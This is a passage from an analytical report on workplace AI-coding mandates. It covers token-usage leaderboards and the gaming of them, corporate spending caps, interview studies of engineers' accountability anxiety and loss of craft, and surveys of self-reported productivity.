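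The stakes seem to have been small. Fortune (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether usage decided much more than "brownie points". Gaming despite such small stakes is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which even a tiny reward for the measured task can pull effort away from other tasks, and it suggests that status among colleagues can be enough of a reward. The design of the measure also matters, because a threshold such as weekly use gives engineers no reason to do more once they have met it, while a ranking rewards every additional token. No one has reported comparable gaming of Amazon's weekly target, perhaps because engineers have little reason to inflate their usage.

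Meta employees built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", according to 听雨 (2026) in *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The leaderboard covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The article also reports that Meta and Shopify included AI use in performance reviews, praising heavy users and criticising people who didn't use AI. Reviews are a much stronger incentive than a virtual title because pay and promotion depend on them.

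One OpenAI employee used 210 billion tokens in a week, or about 350,000 a second, so nobody can have read more than a small fraction of the output. The total may include little new code, because agents reread the same files many times as they work. A high token count can include far more output than anyone has checked.

The quota at the Chinese medical-device company is still the only one with a full record. Most of the use that disappeared under a lower quota there had been repeated or off-task queries. The stories from Amazon and Meta establish that some employees wasted tokens on purpose, but not how many did so or what share of all use this waste made up.

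A quota for AI-written code, like Armstrong's goal of half the code at Coinbase, encourages a different kind of padding. Suppose AI wrote 500 of an engineer's last 1,500 lines, or a third. She can reach half, 1,000 lines of 2,000, without writing any less by hand if she has the AI add 500 lines that the product doesn't need. Someone must maintain those lines, so this padding could harm the software, whereas running an agent on a meaningless task and discarding the result costs money but doesn't change the code.

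Tokenmaxxing is therefore good evidence for Goodhart's law but not, by itself, evidence of worse code.

### Spending caps and new guidance

Companies began to retreat from usage targets in spring 2026, when they saw how much AI was costing them. Uber used up its whole 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. IT之家's *微软为内部“AI热”降温* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechRadar's reporting, cites this as perhaps the clearest example of these costs. Osmonbekov reports that another company, which Axios did not name, spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use of AI, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026).

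Microsoft made the most detailed changes. In June its chief executive, Satya Nadella, admitted that he was a tokenmaxxer and found it "addictive" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"*). He argued that the gain from additional AI use should match its cost. From July each business unit had a target budget for tokens, employees could see their own spending, and Microsoft made GPT-5.6 the default model because it was cheaper. Jay Parikh, an executive vice-president, told staff that the company was not optimising for tokenmaxxing (Moore, 2026, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*). He added that the aim was to get more out of each token, not to use fewer.

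TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* reports that some employees spent between $10,000 and $28,000 a month on tokens, while the median was about $300. The figures are only a rough guide because they cover a tiny share of the workforce, but they suggest that a few people accounted for much of the spending. If so, capping the heaviest users would save money and barely affect the typical engineer's work.

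One Microsoft employee questioned the new rules, asking why a company that had invested so much in AI was now telling staff to economise, and how ordinary customers could afford the products if Microsoft had to worry about the price.

Putting the measures side by side helps to separate the reasons for them.

| 2026 | Change | Main reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| March | Amazon requires two reviewers for changes to about 335 retail systems | Reliability |
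| May | Amazon shuts down Kirorank | Computing costs and pointless use |
| May | Microsoft reportedly plans to withdraw most Claude Code licences by the end of June | None reported; engineers move to Microsoft's own tool |
| June | Meta, Uber and AT&T cap employees' AI use | Cost |
| July | Microsoft sets token budgets and a cheaper default model | Cost, and better results per token |
| October | Amazon tells engineers that token counts are flawed measures | Cost and needless complexity |

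Only the first of these measures responded to failures in running software, and it restricted changes to the code rather than the use of AI. The limits on usage came later and were a response to cost. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) also attributes the wider trend to costs rising without a similar rise in productivity. Disappointing productivity is a reason to spend less on AI even if the code is good.

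Quality was also a concern at some companies. In September Lütke complained that some Shopify workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then had to spend time reviewing. Because he had made AI use a baseline expectation, his complaint counts for more than a critic's would. Reviewing a bad pull request takes an hour of someone's day whether the code cost 50 cents or $50 to generate, and token budgets don't measure that time.

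Commercial interest is a further motive. Microsoft's plan would replace Anthropic's Claude Code with Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot CLI, and Amazon's memo of November 2025 similarly favoured its own tool, Kiro. Microsoft engineers who took up either command-line tool had merged more pull requests than expected, so poor quality seems an unlikely reason for the plan. It was also another decision about the engineers' work that they did not make themselves.

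None of these companies has dropped the expectation that engineers use AI. Parikh said that Microsoft was not slowing its move to become an AI-first company, and Amazon still had its 80% target in October. Some engineers could now face both a minimum and a maximum for their AI use. An engineer near her limit may switch to a weaker model or skip the automated tests and reviews that also consume tokens. It is unknown whether that happens often enough to matter.

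### Managers who track usage and managers who don't

Amazon's new guidance contains the most careful defence of usage tracking from any of these companies. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) concedes that token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes are "deeply flawed" measures because they are disconnected from the long-term effect on customers and the business. Amazon had sometimes used them instead because those long-term effects show up late and are hard to trace to a cause. Terkowitz wrote that turning the measures into targets could raise costs and make the code more complex.

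He argued that the same measures correlate well with the results Amazon wants. He said the teams that had embraced AI most were delivering more, while teams and individuals who were not adopting it or raising their output were "falling behind". Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, quotes the advice that managers should look at the tenth of their people who use AI least, to learn why, and the tenth who use it most, to check that they are delivering correspondingly more.

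The correlation is less reassuring than it sounds. Part of the argument is circular, since anyone who doesn't raise their output measures will seem to fall behind when judged by those measures. Selection effects also weaken it. At the company that ordered its engineers to double output, early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used the tools.

Token use can also stay correlated with delivery despite a good deal of gaming. Suppose three teams use 1, 2 and 3 million tokens and finish 10, 14 and 18 changes. Someone on the third team then leaves agents running with no useful work to do, which raises its total to 9 million. Tokens still rank the three teams correctly, so a manager could truthfully report that teams using more tokens deliver more. But the third team's tokens per change have tripled, and its token count now suggests three times its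 real effort. Amazon's check on the heaviest users is a sensible way to use a poor measure, because it is designed to catch this kind of inflation.

After warning against using the measures as targets, Terkowitz told engineers that it was appropriate to use them, with care, when thinking about their careers. Tilo notes that it is unclear from the memo whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions. The career advice will probably lead ambitious engineers to treat them as targets despite the warning. Amazon also has a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. It should be harder to inflate than a token count, though someone still has to decide what is useful.

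Amazon's guidance makes AI use less compulsory in one respect. An engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why and tell her manager, and Terkowitz called this "a finding, not a failing". The burden of proof stays with the engineer, as it does under Shopify's rule on new hires. Still, an engineer with an accepted way to decline to use AI is better off than one with a quota, and managers learn where the tools fail.

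Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, defended heavy use much more bluntly, saying in March that he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. That is about $20,800 a month, or 24 times what the average developer spent on Claude Code at the company that doubled its output. Huang offered no evidence that spending at this level pays off. Nvidia makes the chips that process the tokens, so he profits when other companies follow his advice.

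Goldman Sachs's head of technology said that tracking individual AI use isn't useful and that he instead looks at how fast the bank's 12,000 engineers get from an idea to working software, Fortune reported in May 2026. Running idle agents or splitting pull requests doesn't shorten that time. Engineers could still shorten it by checking their work less carefully, at least until they have to fix the resulting defects.

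## Interviews: learning time, accountability and craft

Usage records can show that an engineer stopped using an AI tool during a busy month, but not why. In research interviews from 2025 and 2026, some engineers said they had no time to learn the tools because their managers already expected the gains. Others worried about being held accountable for code they hadn't written, or missed writing code themselves. Very few opposed AI itself.

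Interviews are good evidence of how something happens, but poor evidence of how often it happens or how much it matters. For example, an engineer might explain that an agent's change failed to compile the day before a deadline and that she finished the job by hand. Her account makes the sequence clear, and the same thing could happen to others. But people who volunteer for interviews may differ from those who don't, and nobody can convert a conversation into a count of lost hours or defects.

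### Frequent and infrequent users on one team

For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that promotes AI heavily. The paper does not name the company, but five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft and the other four did the research there as interns or as a visitor.

The 54 developers formed 27 pairs. Both members of a pair had the same manager, job title, level, country and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot far more than the other. In April and May 2025 the median frequent user opened it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5. The interviewer first asked the infrequent user what got in the way of using Copilot, then asked the frequent user how to get past the same obstacles. Neither knew a teammate was taking part.

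Both groups ran into similar trouble but responded differently. One infrequent user had an agent make a similar change to about 15 files, got errors, and went back to the "slow and methodic way". A teammate also got poor results at first by typing a few words as if into a search engine, but learned to tell the tool "a short story" about the goal and what had already failed.

Frequent users often described Copilot as a colleague, while infrequent users tended to call it a feature, about as useful as searching Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Miller and colleagues think that seeing the tool as a colleague encourages people to explore it. The reverse could also be true, because someone whose early attempts go well has more reason to call the tool a colleague. The measure of use also has a gap, since a developer who preferred Cursor would count as an infrequent user.

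### The productivity pressure paradox

Many of the developers said managers expected more from them because they had AI. One expected these demands to grow every year, whether or not the tools made people faster. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), another study of developers who use generative AI, includes similar complaints, with one participant describing "general feelings of dread" alongside management hype.

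Miller and colleagues call the result the "productivity pressure paradox". It is a loop:

1. Managers expect higher output because engineers have the tools.
2. Deadlines get tighter.
3. Engineers have no time to find out what the tools do well.
4. They go back to the methods they know.
5. The expected gains don't appear, although managers still want them.

One developer described it as a chicken-and-egg problem, since learning to write good prompts reduces the productivity that good prompts are supposed to provide. The pressure doesn't allow for the J-curve's temporary dip in productivity while people learn. The developers described most of the loop from experience, but how managers react when the gains don't appear is less certain because Miller and colleagues interviewed only engineers.

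The paired design is a problem for the theory because both members of each pair worked for the same manager, yet one had become a frequent user. One developer set aside a whole day to try the tool, while a teammate stuck to uses that others had already shown to work. Pressure from above therefore doesn't explain who learns and who doesn't. It may still slow everyone down, but the study couldn't show that because it had no comparable teams without the pressure.

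### What helped people learn

Generic training was not much use. One developer sometimes had ten or more AI learning sessions on the calendar in a week and ended up not wanting to attend any of them. A colleague's demonstration worked much better. He shared his screen and used Copilot's agent to build a new interface component, a routine task for the team. Both members of the pair interviewed from that team mentioned it.

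It also helped that one part of the company gave people three to five days a semester for learning, which removed the guilt of not working on a deadline. Some teams had "champions", enthusiasts who helped their colleagues and shared their failed prompts as well as their successful ones.

Miller and colleagues draw on these accounts to recommend that each team have one or two experts who spend a tenth of their time helping others, a collection of examples from the team's own code, and protected time such as "AI Fridays" or a temporary break from output expectations. These suggestions are sensible, but the only evidence for them is that participants liked them. Nobody compared the output of teams with and without them.

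The interviews also offer some support for mandates, at least mild ones. Encouragement from leaders often gave developers the confidence to spend time on the tools, and one who had given up was about to try again because of a month of renewed messages. Some developers did little with the tools when leaders said little about them. The complaint was about encouragement without help, and one developer had become "a bit jaded" after hearing leaders repeat "use AI, use AI" without much useful collaboration.

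Miller and colleagues argue that companies should redesign the work instead of leaving each engineer to work out how to be faster, and they give Henry Ford's assembly line as a model. The comparison makes sense as an argument that the company should be responsible for the learning. But Ford's workers had almost no say in the new system, as the researchers acknowledge, so a company that copied it closely would solve the learning problem by taking away engineers' control over their work.

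### Testing the paradox

Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 500 developers over 15 months at companies introducing AI tools, according to Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends* (2026). LeadDev's *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success* (2026) reports that, in Multitudes' data, senior engineers largely stopped increasing their use of AI in the run-up to a product launch and went back to their old ways of working, as the paradox predicts. Junior and mid-level engineers used AI more, to fill gaps in their knowledge and find their way around unfamiliar code.

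This may be because senior engineers have old methods that work, while juniors have less to go back to. The senior engineers also took up AI again after the launch. Short-term pressure therefore seems to delay learning without preventing it, but an engineer with a permanent output target has no quiet period in which to catch up. LeadDev doesn't report how many developers went through the launch, so these findings may come from only a few teams.

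Engineers who use AI more under pressure don't necessarily learn more. *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a study of developer burnout, found that senior developers were more likely than juniors to have access to resources for learning AI, and suggested that tight deadlines leave juniors little time for deliberate study. A junior can ship a feature with an agent's help and learn very little about the code, as the participants in Anthropic's trial did when they studied a new programming library.

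The paradox also assumes that practice helps. The developer-analytics company DX reported in its *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* that people who used AI daily in late 2025 shipped 60% more pull requests than non-users. Much of that gap probably comes from who the daily users are, because by their own estimate AI wrote only 24% of the code they merged. If a non-user merges ten changes and a daily user merges sixteen, the daily user still wrote the equivalent of about twelve by hand, more than the non-user's whole output. AI could have sped up the handwritten part too, for example by answering questions, but people who were already busy and productive would produce the same pattern.

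The company that ordered its engineers to double output is a better test. Gains there grew with AI use, though not steadily over time. The engineers made these gains while working toward the target, so pressure doesn't always prevent them, but they had a year to meet it. The paradox is most convincing for engineers who have short deadlines, proven methods of their own and a tool that takes effort to learn.

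### Longer hours without an order

Multitudes also found that developers merged 27.2% more pull requests after their companies introduced AI, and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. In Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, says interviewees felt additional pressure to get more done, which seemed to contribute to the longer hours. Multitudes' report doesn't prove that AI caused either change.

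The two figures are weaker evidence of overwork than they seem. If all commits grew as fast as pull requests, a team that used to make 100 commits, ten of them in the evening or at weekends, would now make 127, twelve of them outside normal hours. The share made outside normal hours would have fallen from 10% to 9.4%. People may still be working longer, but commit counts can't settle that, because faster tools produce more commits per hour at any time of day. At the company that doubled its output, the share rose, which is stronger evidence of overwork.

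Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, saw the same thing at a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye observed work there for eight months, and the two conducted more than 40 interviews across departments, so the study covers more than engineers. Ye told Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that AI had intensified work in three ways. People took on tasks that others used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They filled the natural pauses in their day by sending prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also did several things at once, running an agent in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

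Scientific American points out that the company had not ordered anyone to use AI. People often found the work exciting in the moment but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back. Engineers also had to help colleagues finish software that those colleagues had half-built with AI.

Ye describes a vicious cycle in which people can do more, so they produce more, and the extra effort becomes the standard that everyone must meet. This is nearly the reverse of Miller and colleagues' productivity pressure paradox, in which high expectations keep people from using AI well. At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, people used AI eagerly, and their success could then raise expectations. Ye predicts that the strain will eventually impair judgement and increase errors, but the study did not measure errors.

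The Berkeley study found strain in a workplace that did not require AI use, so some of the strain that critics blame on mandates can develop where people choose to use AI. Executives therefore can't take employees' eager use of AI as proof that the workload is reasonable.

Checking code also adds work. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey draw on interviews and other comments by engineers at large companies to report that time saved on writing code often goes into auditing it. Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) argue in *At What Cost* that productivity metrics rarely capture this supervision, so managers who see only the faster writing may conclude that engineers have time to spare. This is a position paper with no new data, but its argument follows the logic of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

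### Answering for code that a machine wrote

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI adoption feels. The researchers interviewed 21 people at a software company in Denmark, starting in January 2026, a year after the company began promoting AI. The company builds systems for public health, government administration and taxation, and about half of its 1,200 employees are software engineers.

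The company encouraged AI use but did not require it. It named an "AI ambassador" for each project to promote the tools, made AI a regular topic of company briefings, and introduced an "AI maturity model" with five levels, from novice to running agents. Staff assessed their own level, and managers wanted them to reach the upper ones. This is a mild mandate by He and colleagues' broad definition. The company had not reached its goal of getting half of its engineers to adopt AI.

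Alami and colleagues identified five psychological costs.

| Cost | What people described | What Alami and colleagues link it to | A typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability anxiety | Having to vouch for code they could not fully explain | Unclear rules on permitted AI use, and strict quality standards | Reviewing the agent's plan and then each change |
| Intensified workload | Reading output line by line, and doing more because more was possible | Accountability anxiety | Handing over only work simple enough to check |
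| Uncertainty distress | Not knowing which skills and habits would keep their value | Fast-changing tools, pressure to climb the levels, and few useful examples for some roles | Coding by hand regularly, and avoiding uses without clear permission |
| Disrupted craft identity | Prompting and reading in place of the writing that had defined them | AI taking over the coding | Seeing the job as delivering software, not code |
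| Eroded meaning | Less pride and enjoyment in the finished product | AI taking over the coding | Accepting the loss, or finding the enjoyment outside work |

Anxiety about accountability is closely connected to the heavier workload. One engineer had to link a phone app's notifications to code for Android and iOS and did not know how. Claude's analysis spared him the stress of working it out alone, but he then wondered whether he could stand behind the result. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said. Another said the work would go a lot faster if the team weren't responsible for the code AI produced.

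Customers should be glad of the anxiety described in that second remark, because feeling responsible makes engineers do checks that an output target would tempt them to skip. A company can relieve the anxiety by giving engineers more time to check or by making them feel less responsible, but only the first is good for the software.

The responses fall into three groups. Some people *managed* a cost by closely watching what the AI did. Others *mitigated* it by limiting their exposure. For example, one lead engineer began each day by writing some code by hand because "if you don't use it, you lose it", and others removed sensitive data before using a cloud tool. When neither seemed possible, people *absorbed* the cost. Asked how he dealt with the added mental burden, the same lead engineer said, "I don't. I just keep going."

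### Pressure without a way to comply

Alami and colleagues conclude that AI itself caused the costs and that the company's way of introducing it made them worse. A test manager called measuring people's AI maturity "offensive and uncomfortable" and assumed that her colleagues were using AI partly out of fear, since the news was full of firings. A lead engineer said that his department was pressing people to reach level 4 of AI maturity, but compliance rules on his own work kept him from getting there. The rules allowed only AI models that ran on the company's machines, which were too weak for his experiment to succeed.

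The company also hadn't finished its policy on AI use. Some people, unsure what was allowed, avoided using AI to be safe. Others experimented but kept quiet about it, which undermined the company's plan for projects to try things out and share what they learned. Clear rules would have helped both groups and cost far less than the tools.

These accounts fit the claim that pressure adds harm of its own, but they can't show how much. Everyone in the study worked at one company with the same maturity model, so the study had no comparison group. Engineers at a company that left AI use entirely to personal choice might have felt the same loss of craft.

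### Little opposition to AI itself

Alami and colleagues found little evidence that people opposed AI. Where staff used it less, the main reasons were client and compliance rules, tasks that didn't suit it and lack of time. Heavy users also experienced drawbacks. One architect was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes, but he said that AI was taking the fun out of his job and had made him "a prompt monkey". One tester liked working with it because it found gaps in her tests.

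This finding agrees with METR's experience of developers who refused to do certain tasks without AI. One had avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. A developer can be unwilling to do some tasks without AI and still miss writing code. Executives who interpret complaints about AI as resistance may enforce its use more strictly, which would not help engineers who already use the tools and want more time to check the output.

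Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) report more positive experiences in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*. They followed 22 developers at the German software company SAP for four days, in controlled sessions and in their ordinary work. The developers were generally satisfied with AI, particularly for monotonous and repetitive tasks, and felt more productive. Four days is too short for a sense of lost craft to develop, but the study is a reminder that much of what AI takes over is work few engineers will miss.

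In the Danish interviews, all ten software engineers described anxiety about accountability, distress over uncertainty, disruption to their craft identity and a loss of meaning in their work, and seven described a heavier workload. None of the five senior managers mentioned the loss of craft or meaning. Alami and colleagues suggest that the harm is greatest where AI replaces a job's central activity, which for engineers is writing code.

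The ten-out-of-ten result doesn't mean that nearly all of the company's roughly 600 engineers feel this way. If only one in twenty felt this strongly, that would still be 30 people, enough to fill ten interview places with volunteers. The interviewer also asked directly about concerns and followed up on how people felt, and a single remark was enough for a person to count. Most of the 21 participants had worked in software for more than a decade, so they had more of an old craft to lose than a recent graduate would. When the researchers showed their findings to twelve of the participants, one said that people had talked about some of them in corridors and over lunch but had never confronted them openly. That suggests the feelings went beyond the people in the study, though it is one person's impression.

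### Three kinds of autonomy

People who argue about whether mandates reduce engineers' autonomy often mean different things by autonomy, including the sense of acting by choice that self-determination theory describes. At work, it helps to separate choice of tool, control over method, and authority to delay a release. An engineer building a refund page has choice of tool if she can decide whether to use AI and which product to use. She has control over method if she can write the currency calculation by hand, let an agent do the layout, and decide how closely to check each. She has authority to delay a release if her manager will hold it when she says the page isn't ready.

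Employers often decide which AI tools engineers can use. Participants in *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of how engineers divide work between themselves and AI, described lists of approved tools, bans on other AI products on company devices, and employers who mostly pushed them to use AI. Security and contracts are good reasons for such lists. Engineers at the Danish company had some influence as a group, and their dissatisfaction with GitHub Copilot's code led the company to replace it with Claude after three months. At Miller and colleagues' company, Copilot was the only officially approved tool, but infrequent users could evidently work without it on most days.

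The interviews are most informative about engineers' control over how they work. The senior engineers exercised that control when they went back to their old ways before a launch, as did the Danish engineers when they decided what to delegate. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), based on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, found that their decisions about using AI depended most on whether they could check the result, more than on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One said she used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't judge the answer.

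Using AI only for tasks one can check is a sensible rule, but a usage target works against it. An engineer who must use AI more than she would choose will run out of tasks she can check and start using it on ones she can't. Deadlines can have the same effect, and Bastos and Ribeiro note that some teams' delivery dates already assume that juniors use AI. Their participants also described an "autonomy paradox", in which they felt more capable with AI but less like the owners of the result. A junior can therefore become more independent of senior colleagues while losing some control over the code.

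Authority to delay a release matters most for quality, because it determines whether customers get a late feature or a faulty one when an engineer has doubts. Output targets also threaten this authority most directly, since a postponed change doesn't count towards them. The interviews barely cover it. The closest evidence comes from the Danish company, where one engineer said that management trusted staff to be "the gatekeepers", and another said that his colleagues were scared of being pushed to produce poor quality. An engineer who must answer for a change but can't hold it back has reason to feel the anxiety that Alami and colleagues describe, however good the tool is. None of these researchers report how often engineers tried to hold back AI-written code that they doubted, or how their managers responded.

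## Surveys: what engineers and managers report

Surveys reach far more people than interviews at one company, so they can better show how many engineers feel rushed or anxious. But their results depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Most engineers who answered surveys in 2025 and 2026 reported that AI made them more productive, often by more than company records support. The records agree better with engineers' reports that they write less code and check more of it. There is much less survey evidence on mandates.

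### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked how much useful work they delivered from the point of view of their team or its leaders. The median answers to those questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

AI can raise an engineer's speed more than the value of her work. Suppose she used to finish four fixes a week, at ten hours each. With AI, a fix takes five hours. She finishes six in 30 hours and spends the other ten on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 60 hours by hand and that hardly anyone needs. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is right to say she works three times as fast. But the company got six fixes instead of four and little benefit from the dashboard, so she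 delivered about 1.5 times as much value. Value can also rise more than speed, if AI lets someone do a valuable job she could not have attempted before. An output target doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the dashboard adds merged pull requests just as the fixes do.

METR asked about value in three ways: how long people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of that value they would have delivered in a month without AI. The first and third answers should match, since someone who would have needed two months would have delivered half as much in one. They often didn't, which suggests that people found the questions hard. About two-thirds of respondents gave at least one answer that METR's checks flagged, most often because the shares of working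 time they reported added up to an impossible total. METR removed only the ten worst cases.

The sample is also far from typical of company engineers. Only 87 respondents were software engineers, while 129 were academics or PhD students. METR recruited them through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's own contacts, and about 2% of the people it emailed took part. A response rate that low can badly distort a result. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 get twice as much done with AI and 700 get 10% more. If 4% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, 12 of the 19 answers come from the first group, so the median answer is "twice as much" although most people gained only 10%. METR paid about 70% of its participants, $200 on average, which may have drawn in some people without strong views on AI.

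METR itself gave reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its early-2025 trial had thought AI sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

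Company records offer a rough check on these answers. At the company that ordered its engineers to double output, AI use multiplied pull requests by an estimated 1.46, close to the bottom of the reported range for value. Only the heaviest quarter of AI users reached three times. People who answer a long questionnaire about AI may resemble that quarter more than the average engineer, so their answers could be honest and still mislead an executive who bases a target on them.

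### Hours saved and the missing baseline

METR's respondents thought the gain was growing. Their median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025, made in retrospect, and 2 times for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking development work, found the opposite trend in its surveys. In *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68% of developers reported saving more than ten hours a week with AI. In the 2026 edition, 26% did, and only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

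The sizes of the reported gains are also inconsistent. Even at 1.4 times, the lowest of METR's medians, a 40-hour week would produce what used to take 56 hours, a saving of 16 hours, but barely a quarter of Atlassian's respondents reported saving ten.

The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain much of the gap in levels. The fall within Atlassian's own survey is harder to explain. Engineers may now lose more time correcting AI output, or their baseline may have changed. To report time saved, they must estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and the longer they have used AI, the less they remember of working without it. METR's respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average. An engineer who got used to an agent last year may now count only the extra time saved by this year's version. Public GitHub activity shows no sign that the real gains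 shrank, since commits by Claude Code users rose sharply after a better model arrived in November 2025.

METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who it thinks could give more grounded answers than engineers. In 2025, Atlassian found that managers and developers closely agreed about how much time AI saved, but this is weak confirmation because managers learn much of what they know about their teams from the teams themselves. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees have been lying about how much AI has helped them. If so, a manager who repeats in good faith what her team told her adds no new evidence.

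By 2026, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ. That fits a study of Microsoft's open-source projects, in which the most active contributors did more reviewing after Copilot arrived. Leaders may count more things as correction, such as sending back a colleague's pull request, so the two groups' hours are not strictly comparable.

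### The same engineers six months apart

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, avoided some of these problems by surveying the same people twice. In October 2024, 158 professional engineers who used AI coding assistants answered a questionnaire, and 95 of them answered again in April 2025. In both rounds, 84% of respondents reported that AI had improved their productivity, and none of the 95 moved to a negative view.

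Vella and Blincoe also asked how AI affected feedback loops (how quickly people find out whether something works), cognitive load (mental effort) and flow (the ability to concentrate without interruption). The share of respondents who rated at least one as worse with AI grew from 14% to 27%. The researchers call the combination a "productivity-experience paradox".

The paper's phrase "eroding developer experience" is a little strong for this trend. The rise from 14% to 27% is from about 13 people to 25, and a single "somewhat worse" rating was enough to be counted. On average, people still rated all three aspects as better with AI than without it. Ratings of feedback loops improved, and the declines in the other two could be due to chance. Many people's ratings also rose. On flow, 35% gave a lower rating the second time, and 27% gave a higher one.

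Changes in engineers' experience of work did not correspond to changes in their perceived productivity. Engineers whose concentration suffered were about as likely as others to keep reporting that AI made them productive. A company that asks its staff only about productivity would therefore miss those whose working days are getting worse, including people with the anxiety and loss of craft that engineers described in interviews.

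Answers about how people spent their time are easier to believe because they don't require anyone to put a number on a gain. By April 2025, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing code was the only task with an average above "about the same", and only slightly, but the overall shift from creating code to checking it was larger than chance would explain. Vella and Blincoe suspect that engineers don't count judging an assistant's suggestions as "code review", so the old task categories may not capture much of the checking. Similarly, Microsoft's records show that engineers there reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily.

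The share of engineers who named maintainability as their main worry about AI rose from 3% to 19%, the only significant change among the worries they ranked. Open-source projects that adopted Cursor in those months were accumulating more complicated code. The engineers may have noticed the problem in their own work or read about it.

The researchers recruited most participants through their professional networks, and 41% lived in New Zealand. The survey excluded engineers who avoided AI tools or had stopped using them. It also predates the wide use of agents, so answers about autocomplete and chat may not apply to agents.

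### DORA's survey and the delivery records

DORA's 2025 survey asked nearly 5,000 technology professionals about the results of whole teams. The main result, according to *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), is that AI improves throughput, which for DORA means changes that reach users, but often reduces stability. Google Cloud (2025) describes AI as an amplifier that makes strong teams better and worsens the existing problems of struggling ones.

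Respondents to DORA's survey describe the main application or service they work on (*Survey Questions*), so the results are self-reported rather than drawn from deployment systems. An engineer probably knows roughly how often her team deploys, but she can't easily tell whether AI caused last quarter's failures, so any link to AI has to be inferred by comparing people who rely on it more with people who rely on it less. In *How are developers using AI?*, Google's Salva (2025) called AI a near-universal part of developers' work, which leaves few non-users to compare with.

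More recent records from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code changes, show a different pattern. The company analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter, Confident Commit, reports that the success rate on teams' shared code had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken code sooner, but most teams were not shipping faster. Since the first quarter, activity on engineers' separate copies of the code had grown by 40%, against 17% on the shared version, so teams were starting much more work than they finished.

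DORA's respondents in 2025 reported more speed and less stability, while CircleCI's customers in 2026 had more stability and little extra speed. Both findings could be right, because CircleCI compared months within the same year, after teams had had time to add tests, whereas DORA compared heavier and lighter users of AI at one time. CircleCI's data also cover only what happens before release, so its customers' passing tests don't prove that the live service fails less. Faros's records, like DORA's survey, show failures rising with AI use, but they don't fit DORA's view that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses.

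DORA also puts the initial dip in the productivity J-curve at one to three months, after which output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a podcast episode about DORA's May 2026 report on financial returns. That estimate can help executives decide when to stop excusing bad results. The company that doubled its output saw no such dip in pull requests, but engineers who were still learning could have been slower at work that nobody measured.

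### Trust and the wording of a question

More than 30,000 people in 169 countries answered Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day. About 62% of respondents view AI favourably, slightly more than the 60% that Vella and Blincoe cite for 2025 but less than the over 70% of earlier years.

The headline on trust is much more dramatic. Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% have some trust in AI's output, against 31% a year before. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the news had been that trust was falling. These are the 2026 answers:

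| Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
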